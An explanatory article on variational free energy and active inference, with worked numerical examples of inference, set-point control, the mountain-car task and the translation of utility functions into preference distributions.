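# Free energy as a goal: agents whose preferences are part of their model of the world

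## What is variational free energy?

Variational free energy is a statistical quantity that measures how well a belief about the unseen causes of an observation fits both the observation and a model of how such observations arise. Lower values mean a better fit. Since the mid-2000s, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and a growing number of collaborators have also treated it as the one quantity from which both perception and action follow, so that it fills the role goals have in other theories of agency.

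Those other theories give an agent a model of the world, which it uses to work out what is likely to happen, and a separate utility function (in reinforcement learning, a reward function), which ranks the possible outcomes by how good they are. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) introduces probabilistic models with the example of a farmer who has to decide about fertiliser and can see crop yields but not soil quality. A probability model links fertiliser, yields and soil quality, but it doesn't rank a large harvest above a small one, so it gives the farmer no reason to prefer one action to another. Gottwald and Braun therefore add a utility function over future yields, and the farmer aims for high expected utility when deciding about fertiliser.

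In free-energy accounts, an agent's model of the world also ranks outcomes, by treating the preferred ones as more probable. A farmer whose model makes large future harvests probable and small ones improbable acts to bring about a large harvest. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, specify good behaviour through a probability distribution over desired states, and argue that reward, value and utility are then unnecessary. The idea has some appeal in biology. A successful fish is nearly always in water, as Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) point out in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, so a model of its normal life gives a very low probability to being on dry land, which would also kill it. Researchers dispute whether improbable outcomes and bad ones coincide often enough for probability to replace preference, and the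 answer depends on details of the mathematics.

### A model, an observation and a belief

Suppose an agent needs to know whether its body is warm or cold, and its only signal is a feeling of discomfort, which is either present or absent. The feeling is the *observation*, written o. The body's temperature is a *hidden state*, written s, meaning that it causes observations but the agent cannot observe it directly.

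Before feeling anything, the agent gives the warm state a probability of 0.9 and the cold state 0.1. These probabilities are the *prior*, p(s). The agent also has a *likelihood*, p(o|s), the probability of each observation in each state. Discomfort has probability 0.1 when the body is warm and 0.8 when it is cold. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a probability for every combination of state and observation, and together these form the *generative model*, p(o,s). It is called generative because it can produce simulated data, by drawing a state at random from the prior and then an observation from the likelihood for that state.

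Warmth with discomfort has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and cold with discomfort has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the total probability of discomfort under the model is 0.17. Statisticians call this total, p(o), the *model evidence*. Its negative logarithm, -ln p(o), is the *surprisal* of the observation, here 1.772 nats. Surprisal is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). An observation with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal rises as probability falls. The absence of discomfort, with probability 0.83, has a surprisal of only 0.186 nats.

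Much of the literature calls this quantity "surprise", but Buckley and colleagues prefer "surprisal" because "surprise" has often been confused with the feeling. An outcome can have high surprisal without feeling surprising. For example, any particular order of a well-shuffled pack of cards has a surprisal of about 156 nats, but people aren't surprised to see it.

Once discomfort has occurred, the agent should update its probabilities with Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of each combination that includes discomfort by their total. Warmth gets 0.09 / 0.17 = 0.529 and cold gets 0.471. This revised distribution is the *posterior*, p(s|o). In this field a "belief" is any probability distribution over hidden states, and the word doesn't imply that the agent is aware of anything. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, traces this usage to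 neuroscientists' habit of reading probabilities as degrees of belief.

### The definition and its two useful forms

The definition needs a way to measure how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

KL[q || p] = sum over s of q(s) ln( q(s) / p(s) )

The divergence is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The divergence of the agent's prior from its posterior is 0.323 nats, while that of the posterior from the prior is 0.448 nats.

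Now let q(s) stand for whatever belief the agent actually holds, good or bad. The variational free energy of that belief, given an observation o, is

F = E_q[ln q(s) - ln p(o,s)]

where E_q means an average over the hidden states, weighted by q. Both ingredients are to hand. The agent has its own belief, and it gets p(o,s) by multiplying prior and likelihood. What makes the quantity interesting is that p(o,s) splits into factors in two ways, and each way exposes something different.

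Writing p(o,s) as p(s|o) times p(o) gives

F = -ln p(o) + KL[q(s) || p(s|o)]

Free energy F is thus the surprisal plus the divergence of the belief q from the true posterior. A divergence is never negative, so F is an upper bound on the surprisal, and the two are equal only when q is the posterior. The surprisal does not depend on q, so an agent can perform inference by adjusting q until F stops falling. This moves q towards the posterior without the agent needing to know the posterior. Machine-learning researchers use the same procedure with the sign reversed and call it maximising the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

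Writing p(o,s) instead as p(o|s) times p(s) gives

F = KL[q(s) || p(s)] - E_q[ln p(o|s)]

The divergence in this version is the *complexity* of the belief, the price of moving away from the prior. The average log likelihood is its *accuracy*, which is high when the states the agent believes in would make the observation probable. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy. (A warning about signs: Kenny, and also Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, attach the label "accuracy" to the whole second term, minus sign included, so that in their equations a smaller "accuracy" is the better one.)

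Here are four beliefs that the agent might hold after feeling discomfort, with all figures from the third decimal rounded and in nats:

| Probability given to "warm" | Complexity | Minus accuracy | Free energy | Excess over surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 (the prior) | 0 | 2.095 | 2.095 | 0.323 |
| 0.529 (the posterior) | 0.448 | 1.324 | 1.772 | 0 |
| 0.200 | 1.363 | 0.639 | 2.002 | 0.230 |
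| 0 (certainly cold) | 2.303 | 0.223 | 2.526 | 0.754 |

If an agent ignores the discomfort and keeps its prior, its belief has zero complexity but explains the feeling badly. Certainty that the body is cold explains the feeling best, but its complexity is so high that it has the highest free energy of the three beliefs. The posterior balances accuracy against complexity and has the lowest F, 1.772. No belief can bring F below this value, because it is the surprisal of the observation, which doesn't depend on the belief. Only a different observation could have a lower surprisal. Action matters for this reason, since an agent that can warm itself can change what it feels next.

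### Why anyone settles for a bound

The agent in the example didn't need free energy, because it could find the surprisal with one addition and the posterior with one division. Exact calculation becomes harder in larger models because the evidence p(o) is a sum over every possible hidden state. Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of terms, so thirty variables give more than a billion. A brain, or a robot with a camera, faces far more than thirty unknowns. For continuous states the sum becomes an integral, which Buckley and colleagues note may have no closed-form solution.

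The solution is to search only among beliefs with a convenient form. *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, by Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Zemel, describes an early example, a network trained to compress 200 small images of curves. The network had four groups of six units and coded each image by choosing one unit from every group, which makes 1,296 possible codes. A full posterior would need a probability for each code, and the number of codes grows exponentially with the number of groups. Hinton and Zemel instead treated the groups as independent, so they needed only 24 probabilities. The groups are not independent in the true posterior, so the free energy was an overestimate, but it still served as a target for training. New images of the same kind took about 25 bits to describe, compared with about 40 for a network with all 24 units in a single group.

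The *mean-field* approximation treats the hidden variables as independent. Kenny describes the standard algorithm, which updates the belief about one group of variables while holding the others fixed, then moves on to the next group. Each update reduces the divergence, but the algorithm can stop at a local minimum, a belief that no single update improves even though a better belief exists. Gottwald and Braun add that full independence suits sequences of events poorly, because one state leads to the next. Another simplification, common in models of the brain, assumes that beliefs and noise follow bell curves. Free energy then reduces roughly to a sum of squared prediction errors, each weighted by its *precision*, the inverse of its variance, so that errors in a reliable signal count for more.

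When an agent's beliefs are restricted to a particular family, some gap usually remains between F and the surprisal. The agent cannot measure this gap without the true posterior. When its free energy falls, the observations may have become more probable under its model, or its belief may only have moved closer to the true posterior for the same observations. Anyone who infers from a system's falling free energy that it avoids improbable states has to rule out the second explanation.

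### Where the name comes from

In thermodynamics the Helmholtz free energy of a system is its energy minus its temperature times its entropy, and it measures the most work one can extract from the system at constant temperature and volume. Variational free energy has the same outline:

F = E_q[-ln p(o,s)] - H[q]

Here -ln p(o,s) corresponds to the energy, and H[q] is the entropy of the belief, which measures how spread out the belief is. The temperature does not appear, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

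Physicists used the method before statisticians did. Richard Feynman used variational techniques of this kind to turn hard integrals into easier optimisation problems. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp applied them to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, which Gottwald and Braun credit with introducing variational Bayesian inference. Hinton and Zemel's work on compression, from about the same time, explains why entropy is subtracted in the free energy. If a sender has two equally long codes for an image, the choice between them can carry one bit of another message, so the image in effect takes one bit less to send. In general, the saving equals the entropy of the choice. Hinton and Zemel observed that expected code length minus entropy has exactly the form of Helmholtz's free energy. The way of choosing codes that minimises it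 is the Bayesian posterior.

Two years later Peter Dayan, Hinton, Radford Neal and Zemel called a related network the Helmholtz machine. The name fits both Hermann von Helmholtz's free energy and his work on the senses, in which he proposed that perceivers use internal models to interpret sensory input. According to Gottwald and Braun, he never connected the two ideas. Friston then brought variational free energy into neuroscience, at first to interpret responses in the cortex and later as a general principle covering action.

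Variational free energy resembles the free energy of physics only in its mathematical form. It is measured in nats rather than joules, and a low value doesn't mean that a brain is using little metabolic energy. Kenny complains that Friston's early writings often conflate the two quantities and that this has confused many readers. The complaint is fair as a description of how the work was received, though Friston and colleagues did warn against this confusion in 2009. Economists and reinforcement-learning researchers also use "free energy" for a trade-off between expected utility and the resources used in deliberation. Gottwald and Braun treat this as a separate notion with a different motivation, since it starts from a utility function, which Friston proposes to do without.

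### A tool, a way to build agents, and a claim about nature

Variational free energy, as described so far, is a tool for approximate inference that can be used without modelling an agent. A statistician can minimise it to fit a model to hospital records, and the only question is whether the approximation is good enough. Gottwald and Braun compare it to other measures of error, such as the squared difference between two numbers. Saying that a distribution minimises free energy relative to some model is like saying that a number minimises its squared distance from a target. Such a statement is nearly empty until somebody specifies the model or the target.

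*Active inference* is a way to build agents or model existing ones. Its designers treat both perception and action as inference under a generative model, and they write the agent's goals into the model's probabilities. We can judge it like other designs, by what the agents do and how well their behaviour matches that of animals and people.

The *free energy principle* is the claim that systems in nature which keep themselves distinct from their surroundings can be described as minimising variational free energy. Its defenders argue for it from the physics of systems that persist. Buckley and colleagues stress that free energy is not a directly measurable physical quantity, because its value depends on interpreting a brain's variables as encoding probabilities. Testing the principle on a real animal therefore requires first deciding what in the animal counts as the belief and what counts as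 the model.

Writers in the field constantly conflate these ideas, and Kenny notes that the standard textbook does so in its title, but they are less closely connected logically than this suggests. Variational inference works well in machine learning whether or not any organism uses it, so its success there is no evidence for the free energy principle. An engineer can build an active-inference agent while thinking the principle false or meaningless, and Kenny derives such agents from standard mean-field methods without appealing to it. Authors also define the principle differently. Millidge and colleagues apply it to self-organising systems in general, whereas Kenny describes it as a thesis about how biological agents choose among courses of action, which is a much narrower claim and easier to imagine being wrong.

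Active-inference papers often say "policy" where they mean a plan. A *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions, such as "close the window, then light the fire". A *policy* is a rule that selects an action according to the state the agent is in, or believes it is in, such as "light the fire whenever it is cold". If the room warms up in the meantime, someone following the plan still lights the fire, while someone following the policy does not. Millidge and colleagues define policies as sequences of actions, and later models assign an expected free energy to such sequences. In 2009, Friston and colleagues still used the word in the ordinary sense, for the way action depends on sensory signals.

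## How can minimising free energy make an agent pursue a goal?

An agent can lower its free energy by changing its belief to fit what it observes, or by acting so that it observes something that fits its model better. Changing its belief can lower free energy only to the surprisal of the current observation, so the agent has to act to lower it further.

For the agent that feels discomfort and doesn't know whether its body is warm or cold, this limit is 1.772 nats. Suppose the agent now lights a fire and the discomfort stops. Comfort has a surprisal of only 0.186 nats, and free energy falls to this value once the agent raises its probability of being warm to 0.976. The agent has a model in which its body is usually warm and a warm body usually feels comfortable, together with a rule to reduce free energy. The prior that its body is warm has worked as a goal, even though the agent has no utility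 function that ranks comfort above discomfort.

A different prior would give the agent a different goal. If the model gave the cold state a probability of 0.9, discomfort would have a probability of 0.73 and comfort 0.27. The same rule would then lead the agent to put the fire out.

### Body temperature as a worked example

With continuous quantities, the agent can act by following a slope. Let y be the temperature it senses, m its belief about its actual temperature, and 37 degrees the mean of its prior. If sensor noise and the prior both follow bell curves, then, leaving out terms that neither perception nor action changes,

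F = (Ps/2)(y - m)^2 + (Pp/2)(m - 37)^2

Here Ps is the precision the agent gives to its senses, and Pp is the precision of its prior. Free energy rises as the belief moves away from either the reading or 37.

Perception and action both use *gradient descent*, which means changing a quantity in small steps in the direction that lowers F. The belief changes at a rate proportional to Ps(y - m) + Pp(37 - m), so the reading and the prior pull it in different directions. Action, a, does not appear in F at all. It can lower F only by changing the reading, so its rule is

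rate of change of a = (dy/da) × Ps(m - y)

where dy/da is the effect of the action on the reading.

Suppose the body has cooled to 35 degrees and the agent believes its temperature is 35, with Ps = 1 and Pp = 4. Free energy is then 8. Perception moves the belief to 36.6, the average of 35 and 37 weighted by their precisions, and free energy falls to 1.6. The agent now believes it is warmer than its senses indicate, and this mismatch drives it to warm itself, for example by shivering. The reading and the belief then rise until they meet at 37, where free energy is zero.

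A less precise prior changes the figures as follows:

| | Pp = 4 | Pp = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy at the start (y = m = 35) | 8 | 0.5 |
| Belief after perception | 36.6 | 35.4 |
| Free energy after perception | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Initial push to act, Ps(m - y) | 1.6 | 0.4 |

With the weaker prior, the belief stays close to the evidence and the push to act is a quarter as strong. Even this weak push will eventually bring the body to 37 degrees if nothing else changes. But agents normally learn, using today's posterior as tomorrow's prior. After two readings of 35, an agent that started with Pp = 0.25 would expect a temperature of about 35.2 and have little reason to act. The stronger prior would also shift, but only to 36.3. A prior therefore behaves as a goal when it is precise relative to the senses, because the agent mostly changes the world to match it. If the prior is imprecise, the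 agent mostly revises it instead.

*Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a paper on fatigue and depression, applies this idea to how the body regulates itself. The mean of a prior is the set-point of some bodily quantity, and its variance is the range the body can tolerate, which is very narrow for blood oxygen and wider for blood pressure. To stop experience from changing the set-point, the model holds the prior fixed, which amounts to giving sensory input zero precision in learning. In a simulation, raising the precision of the prior from 1 to 4 made the simulated body correct a disturbance of the same size much faster, but also react more to sensory noise.

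In that model, the precision of the senses does not affect action, because only the prior's precision enters the rule for acting. It does affect action in the formula above, where an agent that gave its senses no weight would register no mismatch and do nothing. The senses must therefore have some weight, but less than the prior.

Buckley and colleagues simulated a similar agent that could move along a line towards or away from a source of heat. It started at a temperature of 20, had a desired temperature of 4, and gave equal precision to its senses and its model. While it could not move, it reduced free energy through inference alone, and its belief about the temperature settled between the two values. Once it could act, it reduced free energy further by moving away from the heat until the sensed temperature and the belief both reached 4. The agent's model described a world in which temperature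 drifts to the desired value by itself, and it contained no instruction to move. In the simulated world, the temperature stayed constant unless the agent moved.

These agents act because they believe something false. If the cooled agent believed that its temperature was exactly 35, m - y would be zero and it would not shiver. One may therefore doubt whether a single model can both describe the world and specify what the agent wants. The errors can be large. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) describes an agent whose model included an imaginary spring that pulled a block to its target. The agent moved the block to the target while its estimates of the block's position and velocity were very inaccurate.

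### How the agent knows what to do

The rule for action includes dy/da, so the agent needs to know how its actions affect its senses. Buckley and colleagues admit that an inborn model of this kind seems troublesome at first glance. The usual answer is that the brain needs to predict only the signals from its own muscles and joints. According to *Predictions not commands*, motor reflexes then produce movements that reduce the errors in these predictions. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes contract the muscles until the sensations match. What the person sees or hears also changes, but only as a result of the movement. The brain therefore needs a much simpler model of how its actions affect its senses, though this leaves open how it finds the right predictions for a task such as catching a ball.

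The agent also controls only what it senses. If its thermometer reads one degree too high, it will hold its body at 36 degrees, with a free energy of zero. Friston and colleagues recognise that keeping sensory signals within a narrow range does not guarantee that an animal's actual state stays within one. They assume that natural selection has given animals senses that carry enough information about their states. That is reasonable for senses that have long mattered to survival, but an engineer who builds a robot has to check that its sensors carry enough information.

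### An agent that expects to keep moving

A goal of this kind can also be a pattern of movement. In their 2009 paper, Friston and colleagues built an agent that expected to move as if on a Lorenz attractor. The attractor is the path traced by a set of three equations, and it loops around two centres without ever repeating itself. The environment had no tendency to produce this movement, since everything in it decayed to zero without action or outside forces.

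The agent's expectations about its own motion had a log-precision of 16, or a standard deviation of about 0.00034, which is tiny compared with the movements it predicted. It therefore hardly revised its predictions when the environment failed to move it as expected. Instead, it acted to produce the predicted movement, and so traced out the attractor. Friston and colleagues then disturbed one of its three coordinates with a smoothly varying force. The agent's actions countered the force, and its path stayed essentially the same. When they repeated the disturbed simulation with action switched off, the agent wandered randomly around the environment's resting point.

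This last run shows that the agent's actions produced the pattern. Friston and colleagues call the example almost trivial because they had written the desired motion into the model. They also suggest that engineers could use the method to prescribe robust movements for robots.

### The mountain car

The second task was harder. In the *mountain-car problem*, a standard test in reinforcement learning, a car starts in a valley and has to park on the hill to its right. Its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so it has to reverse up the opposite hill and use the momentum from coming back down. An agent that always reduces its distance from the target will fail. Reinforcement-learning methods typically solve this by learning a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from each combination of position and velocity.

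Friston and colleagues' agent had no value function and received no reward. It succeeded because it expected to move along a route that led to the target. It learned this expectation through training the researchers had arranged.

They first chose a desired distribution over the car's states, a bell curve centred on the parking place. They then added artificial forces, which depended on the car's position and velocity, to the simulated landscape. A numerical optimiser adjusted these forces until the distribution of states an undriven car would occupy over time matched the desired one as closely as possible. In the altered landscape, the forces took the car up the opposite hill and then across to the target without a driver. The forces were subject to the same limit as the engine, so the engine could later reproduce their effect.

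The agent then rode in the car with its actions switched off. In each of 16 trials, a random push sent the car away from the target and the artificial forces brought it back. The agent already had the correct form of the equations of motion and needed to learn only their parameters. By the end, its estimates roughly matched the values the optimiser had found.

For the test, Friston and colleagues removed the artificial forces, stopped the agent from learning and let it act. The agent still expected the landscape to carry the car along the route. When it didn't, the agent supplied the missing force itself. The car backed up the opposite hill, gathered speed and climbed to the target, where the agent kept applying a small force to stop it sliding back. A simulated wind made very little difference, because the agent did not expect it and acted to cancel its effect.

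The agent thus needed no reward, but the desired distribution served the same purpose when its training was designed, and the optimiser found a way to reach it. Friston and colleagues anticipate the objection that they did all the hard work themselves by creating the controlled environment. They reply that the desired states are in the researchers' minds, not the agent's. The agent never has to optimise a policy and only has to learn how its world behaves.

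This is a fair description of the agent, but it limits what the simulation proves. The simulation shows that learned expectations can produce skilful behaviour that withstands disturbances, without any reward signal. It does not explain how an agent could discover that behaviour, which is the main problem reinforcement learning tries to solve. Comparing the 16 trials with the hundreds or thousands that value-learning can take is also unfair, because the optimiser had found a solution before the first trial.

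In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2011), Friston and Ao describe the earlier training as supervised learning and try a version without it. They give the agent a cost function, which marks the target as attractive and everywhere else as costly. The agent's model represents cost as an expectation about friction. The agent expects negative friction, which would speed the car up, everywhere except at the target, where it expects strong friction. It acts to fulfil both expectations, so the car rushes around the valley until it comes across the target and stops there. The agent succeeds at the first attempt, without a value function. However, it already knows the shape of the landscape, and the cost function specifies which states are good, much as a reward function would.

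Friston and colleagues also simulated what happens when the 2009 agent's goal loses precision. As they reduced the precision of its expectations about motion, the car at first rocked back and forth until it had more than enough speed to reach the target. With less precision it kept rocking at the bottom of the valley, and with less still it stopped working against gravity. They compare this with the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease, on the hypothesis that the brain signals precision with dopamine. The simulation illustrates the hypothesis but is not evidence for it, because it includes no patient data.

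### Free energy and ordinary controllers

Engineers were building machines that hold a quantity at a chosen value, called the set-point, long before anyone applied free energy to action. The most common design is the *PID controller*, short for proportional-integral-derivative. It measures the error, the difference between the set-point and the current reading, and responds to the error's size, accumulated total and rate of change. Three numbers called gains set the strength of these responses. PID controllers and versions without the derivative term make up more than 90% of controllers in industry, according to *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019).

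The temperature agent is already a controller of this family. If perception is fast, its action changes at a rate proportional to 37 - y, so the amount of action at any time depends on the accumulated error. This is integral control. Baltieri and Buckley obtain all three terms by letting the agent also sense how fast the reading is changing and how fast that rate is itself changing. They assume that the agent has a linear model in which the sensed quantity returns almost immediately to its set-point, and that this expectation outweighs the senses. The agent's belief then stays at the set-point. Its rule for action becomes

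rate of change of a = P0(r - y) + P1(r' - y') + P2(r'' - y'')

where r is the set-point, one prime marks a rate of change and two primes mark the rate at which that rate changes. The equation has the same form as a standard PID controller. The precisions P0, P1 and P2, which the agent gives to the three sensory signals, are the integral, proportional and derivative gains.

The derivation also assumes that an action changes the reading, its rate of change and its acceleration by equal amounts. Baltieri and Buckley acknowledge that this is generally false, but the controller still works. They take this as evidence that an agent can regulate its surroundings with a very rough model of them. This matters for simple organisms such as bacteria, which can hardly carry a detailed model of their environment. Biologists have nevertheless found integral control in the way bacteria follow chemical gradients.

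Baltieri and Buckley tested the idea on a simulated car with a target speed of 10 km/h. After 150 seconds they applied a force that the agent's model did not include, such as a wind or a change of slope, and the car soon returned to its target speed. They then let the agent adjust its own sensory precisions to reduce free energy, which amounts to tuning the controller's gains, and stopped the tuning before they applied the force. In a comparison on 20 cars with different starting precisions, the tuned controllers built up less error after the disturbance. However, tuning also made the controllers more sensitive to measurement noise and the cars' speed more variable.

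Supporters of active inference can point out that this equivalence explains a successful technology, PID control, as a special case of their theory and interprets its gains as degrees of confidence. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the field, adds that the derivation exposes PID control's hidden assumptions and suggests how to extend the method to more complicated systems. A sceptic can reply that the controllers worked well without this interpretation, and that an engineer still has to choose the set-point. Both are right, since the equivalence shows that minimising free energy is enough to produce goal-directed regulation, but not that regulation requires a new theory.

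Roboticists still use the continuous scheme. *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (2025) applies it to a robot with a wheeled base and an arm. The base and the arm have separate generative models, linked by predictions and prediction errors that coordinate the movement of the whole body. *Efficient and robust control with spikes that constrain free energy* (2026) compares a newer method, based on spiking neurons, with the established method of gradient descent on free energy.

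### Present errors and possible futures

Gradient descent on variational free energy corrects errors that already exist. The temperature agent responds to the current mismatch between its belief and its senses, so it shivers when it is cold but would not put on a coat before going out into the snow. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* simulates a body that does prepare for a disturbance, by raising its set-point from 1 to 2 in advance. But its forecast of the disturbance comes from another model, which the paper does not specify.

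The mountain car reverses away from its target because the detour is part of the motion it has learned to expect. Although it seems to look ahead, it never compares reversing with driving forwards. If its prior had specified only the parking place and no route, the car would have driven straight towards the target and failed to climb the hill.

Later mountain-car agents do compare possible futures. The one in *Bayesian policy selection using active inference* (2019) uses a learned model to simulate random sequences of actions, gives each sequence a score called its *expected free energy*, and selects sequences that take the car to the top. The agent in *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference* (2020) looks 90 steps ahead and can change its plan every 30 steps. In both cases, people still supplied the preferences by driving the car up the hill themselves, but the 2020 agent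 took only its preferred final state from the demonstration and had to find the route itself. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri write in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) that how designers should specify such preferences has received very little attention.

These agents need a new score because variational free energy is defined for an observation the agent has already made. A plan's outcomes haven't happened yet, and the same plan could lead to several different observations. In *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), agents minimise variational free energy to perceive and learn, and expected free energy to choose their actions. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes planning as using a prior that favours paths with low expected free energy, which is calculated by averaging over the observations that might follow.

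## Can a reward function be rewritten as a probability model?

People supplied the preferences of the later mountain-car agents by driving the car up the hill themselves. A designer who already has a reward function can skip the demonstration and turn the function into a probability distribution. If u(x) is the utility of outcome x, the distribution is

p~(x) = exp(b u(x)) / Z

The exponential makes every value positive. Z is the sum of exp(b u(x)) over all outcomes, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The positive number b sets how steeply probability rises with utility. Active-inference researchers call p~ a *preference distribution*, or *prior preferences*.

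Taking logarithms shows that the surprisal of an outcome under p~ is ln Z - b u(x), a constant minus a multiple of its utility. Suppose that an action leads to outcomes with probabilities q(x). The expected surprisal is then

E_q[-ln p~(x)] = ln Z - b E_q[u(x)]

No action changes Z or b, so the action with the lowest expected surprisal is the one with the highest expected utility. In *Decision, Inference, and Information*, Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025) do the reverse and recover a utility function from a preference distribution by setting u(x) = ln p~(x). This makes every utility zero or negative, which is harmless because adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change which action has the highest expected utility.

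For example, let three outcomes have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and let b be 1. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, so Z is 11.107 and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The surprisals are 0.408, 1.408 and 2.408 nats, and each unit of utility lost adds exactly one nat.

### Making the world easy to describe

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, reached the same result through information theory. An efficient code gives short strings to probable messages and long strings to improbable ones, as Morse code gives the letter "e" a single dot. In the best code for a distribution, the length of each string is the surprisal of its message in bits. Expected surprisal under p~ is therefore the average length of a description of the world, using the best code for p~.

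Wentworth gives the example of building a house. If a code gives short descriptions to worlds with a house and long ones to worlds with piles of lumber, a builder who turns the lumber into a house shortens the description of the world. Any utility function yields a code that gives shorter descriptions to preferred worlds, so one can interpret anyone who maximises expected utility as trying to make the world look like a particular model. Wentworth suspected that Friston had already said this. A commenter on the post, mattmacdermott, confirmed it, pointing out that Wentworth's average description length is exactly the part of Friston's expected free energy that measures fit to preferences.

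Wentworth warns, however, that this "model" describes the world the agent is working towards and is not the agent's model of the world. The agent still needs predictions, q(x), of where its actions will lead. So the translation alone replaces a model and a utility function with two probability distributions. Anyone who wants a single model has to combine them, and researchers have done this in several ways that lead to different behaviour.

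### Getting the best outcome or matching the target

The expected surprisal of outcomes drawn from q under another distribution p~ is called their *cross-entropy*. It splits into two parts:

E_q[-ln p~(x)] = H[q] + KL[q || p~]

The first part is the entropy of the outcomes, or how unpredictable they are. The second is their divergence from the preference distribution. An agent that minimises the sum maximises expected utility, but an agent that minimises only the divergence does something else. The following table compares three patterns of outcomes for the utilities 2, 1 and 0, with rounded figures:

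| Probabilities of best, middle and worst | Expected utility | Cross-entropy | Entropy | KL[q \|\| p~] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.408 | 0 | 0.408 |
| 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.575 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.008 | 0.950 | 0.057 |

Always getting the best outcome gives the lowest cross-entropy and the highest utility. However, its divergence from p~ is 0.408, because p~ gives some probability to the other outcomes. An agent that minimises divergence would therefore make choices that conflict with the original utilities. It would rather match p~ exactly, and get the worst outcome 9% of the time, than always get the best. It would even prefer the lottery in the last row, which has a 20% chance of the worst outcome, to getting the best outcome for certain.

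Descriptions of the translation can obscure this difference. Sweeney and colleagues point out that expected utility, defined as the average of ln p~, can never exceed minus the entropy of the outcomes, and that it reaches this ceiling when the outcomes match p~. But the ceiling depends on the distribution of outcomes, so reaching it need not maximize expected utility. Matching p~ gives an expected utility of -0.832, which equals its ceiling. Always getting the best outcome gives a higher expected utility, -0.408, even though this is below its ceiling of 0.

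The two objectives agree when every available action leaves the outcomes equally unpredictable. Wentworth shows that one can always arrange this by describing the outcomes in more detail. Suppose an agent can let either a coin or a die determine some result. If the coin flip and the die roll both happen regardless of the choice, and the full outcome includes both, the entropy is the same whichever one the agent uses. The preference distribution treats all values of the unused details as equally good. Minimising divergence over these fuller outcomes is then the same as maximising expected utility, but it no longer means matching the original p~.

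Gottwald and Braun find both objectives in the literature. An early version of active inference from 2013 scored actions by the divergence between predicted and desired outcomes, so its agents tried to match the desired distribution. Later versions also penalise actions that lead to states with unpredictable observations. Expected-utility models instead favour actions whose outcomes have a high desired probability. Gottwald and Braun question whether a desired distribution is a good way to state preferences, though they note it could describe someone content with a wide range of outcomes. But a utility function that is flat across that range would also describe such a person, without giving them a reason to visit all of it.

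### What the translation needs

The sum Z has to be finite. If an agent's utility is the number of paperclips in existence, and this number has no upper limit, the exponentials add up to infinity. The same happens if infinitely many outcomes are equally good. Arbitrarily bad outcomes cause no trouble, since their probabilities approach zero.

When a commenter raised the paperclip problem, Wentworth answered that one can cap the number of paperclips and then let the cap rise. In the limit, the description of every outcome becomes infinitely long, but the differences in length between outcomes stay finite, so the agent can still compare them. This works for an agent that maximises expected utility, but not for one that tries to match p~, because the limit is no longer a proper distribution.

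The designer must also choose b. A person's preferences don't determine it, because doubling every utility leaves them unchanged. An agent that maximises expected utility behaves the same whatever the value of b, but b strongly affects the behaviour of an agent that matches p~. With b = 5, the three probabilities in the example become 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, and matching them gives an expected utility of 1.993. With b = 0.1, they are 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301, and the expected utility is only 1.067. The value of b also matters if the agent adds another quantity measured in nats to its score, such as the information it expects to gain, because one nat is then worth 1/b units of utility.

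Matching also depends on how the designer divides up the outcomes. Suppose the worst outcome comes in ten equally bad varieties, and the designer lists them separately. Together they now get a probability of 0.497, so an agent that matches p~ would aim for a bad outcome about half the time, even though the preferences haven't changed. The designer can avoid this by choosing a baseline distribution p0(x) and setting p~(x) proportional to p0(x) exp(b u(x)). If the original outcome's baseline probability is divided among the ten varieties, their total probability under p~ is the same as before the split. The designer then has to justify the choice of baseline.

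### Steering as little as possible

In *KL control*, the baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing. Emanuel Todorov introduced this class of problems in the 2000s, and Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, turned the whole of it into probabilistic inference. Let p0 be the probabilities of the paths a system might take without control, and let R be the total cost of the states along a path. The agent chooses new path probabilities p to minimise

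KL[p || p0] + E_p[R]

The first term is a penalty for steering, which grows as the agent pushes the system further from its natural behaviour. The best p is p0(path) exp(-R(path)) / Z. This is the baseline version of the translation, with cost in place of utility.

For example, an unsteered boat might drift left or right with equal probability. Going left carries a penalty of 2, and going right carries none. Letting the boat drift has an expected penalty of 1. Making sure that it goes right has a steering penalty of ln 2, or 0.693. The best solution sends it right with probability 0.881, for a total expected penalty of 0.566. The agent always prefers going right, but the steering penalty makes it best to leave some chance of going left.

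The same assumption makes longer problems much easier. Control theorists normally solve them with the *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that could follow. The equation includes a search for the best action, so it isn't linear, and solving it for a large system is hard. In KL control, let z(x) be exp(-C), where C is the lowest expected cost from state x onwards. Then

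z(x) = exp(-R(x)) × sum over x' of p0(x'|x) z(x')

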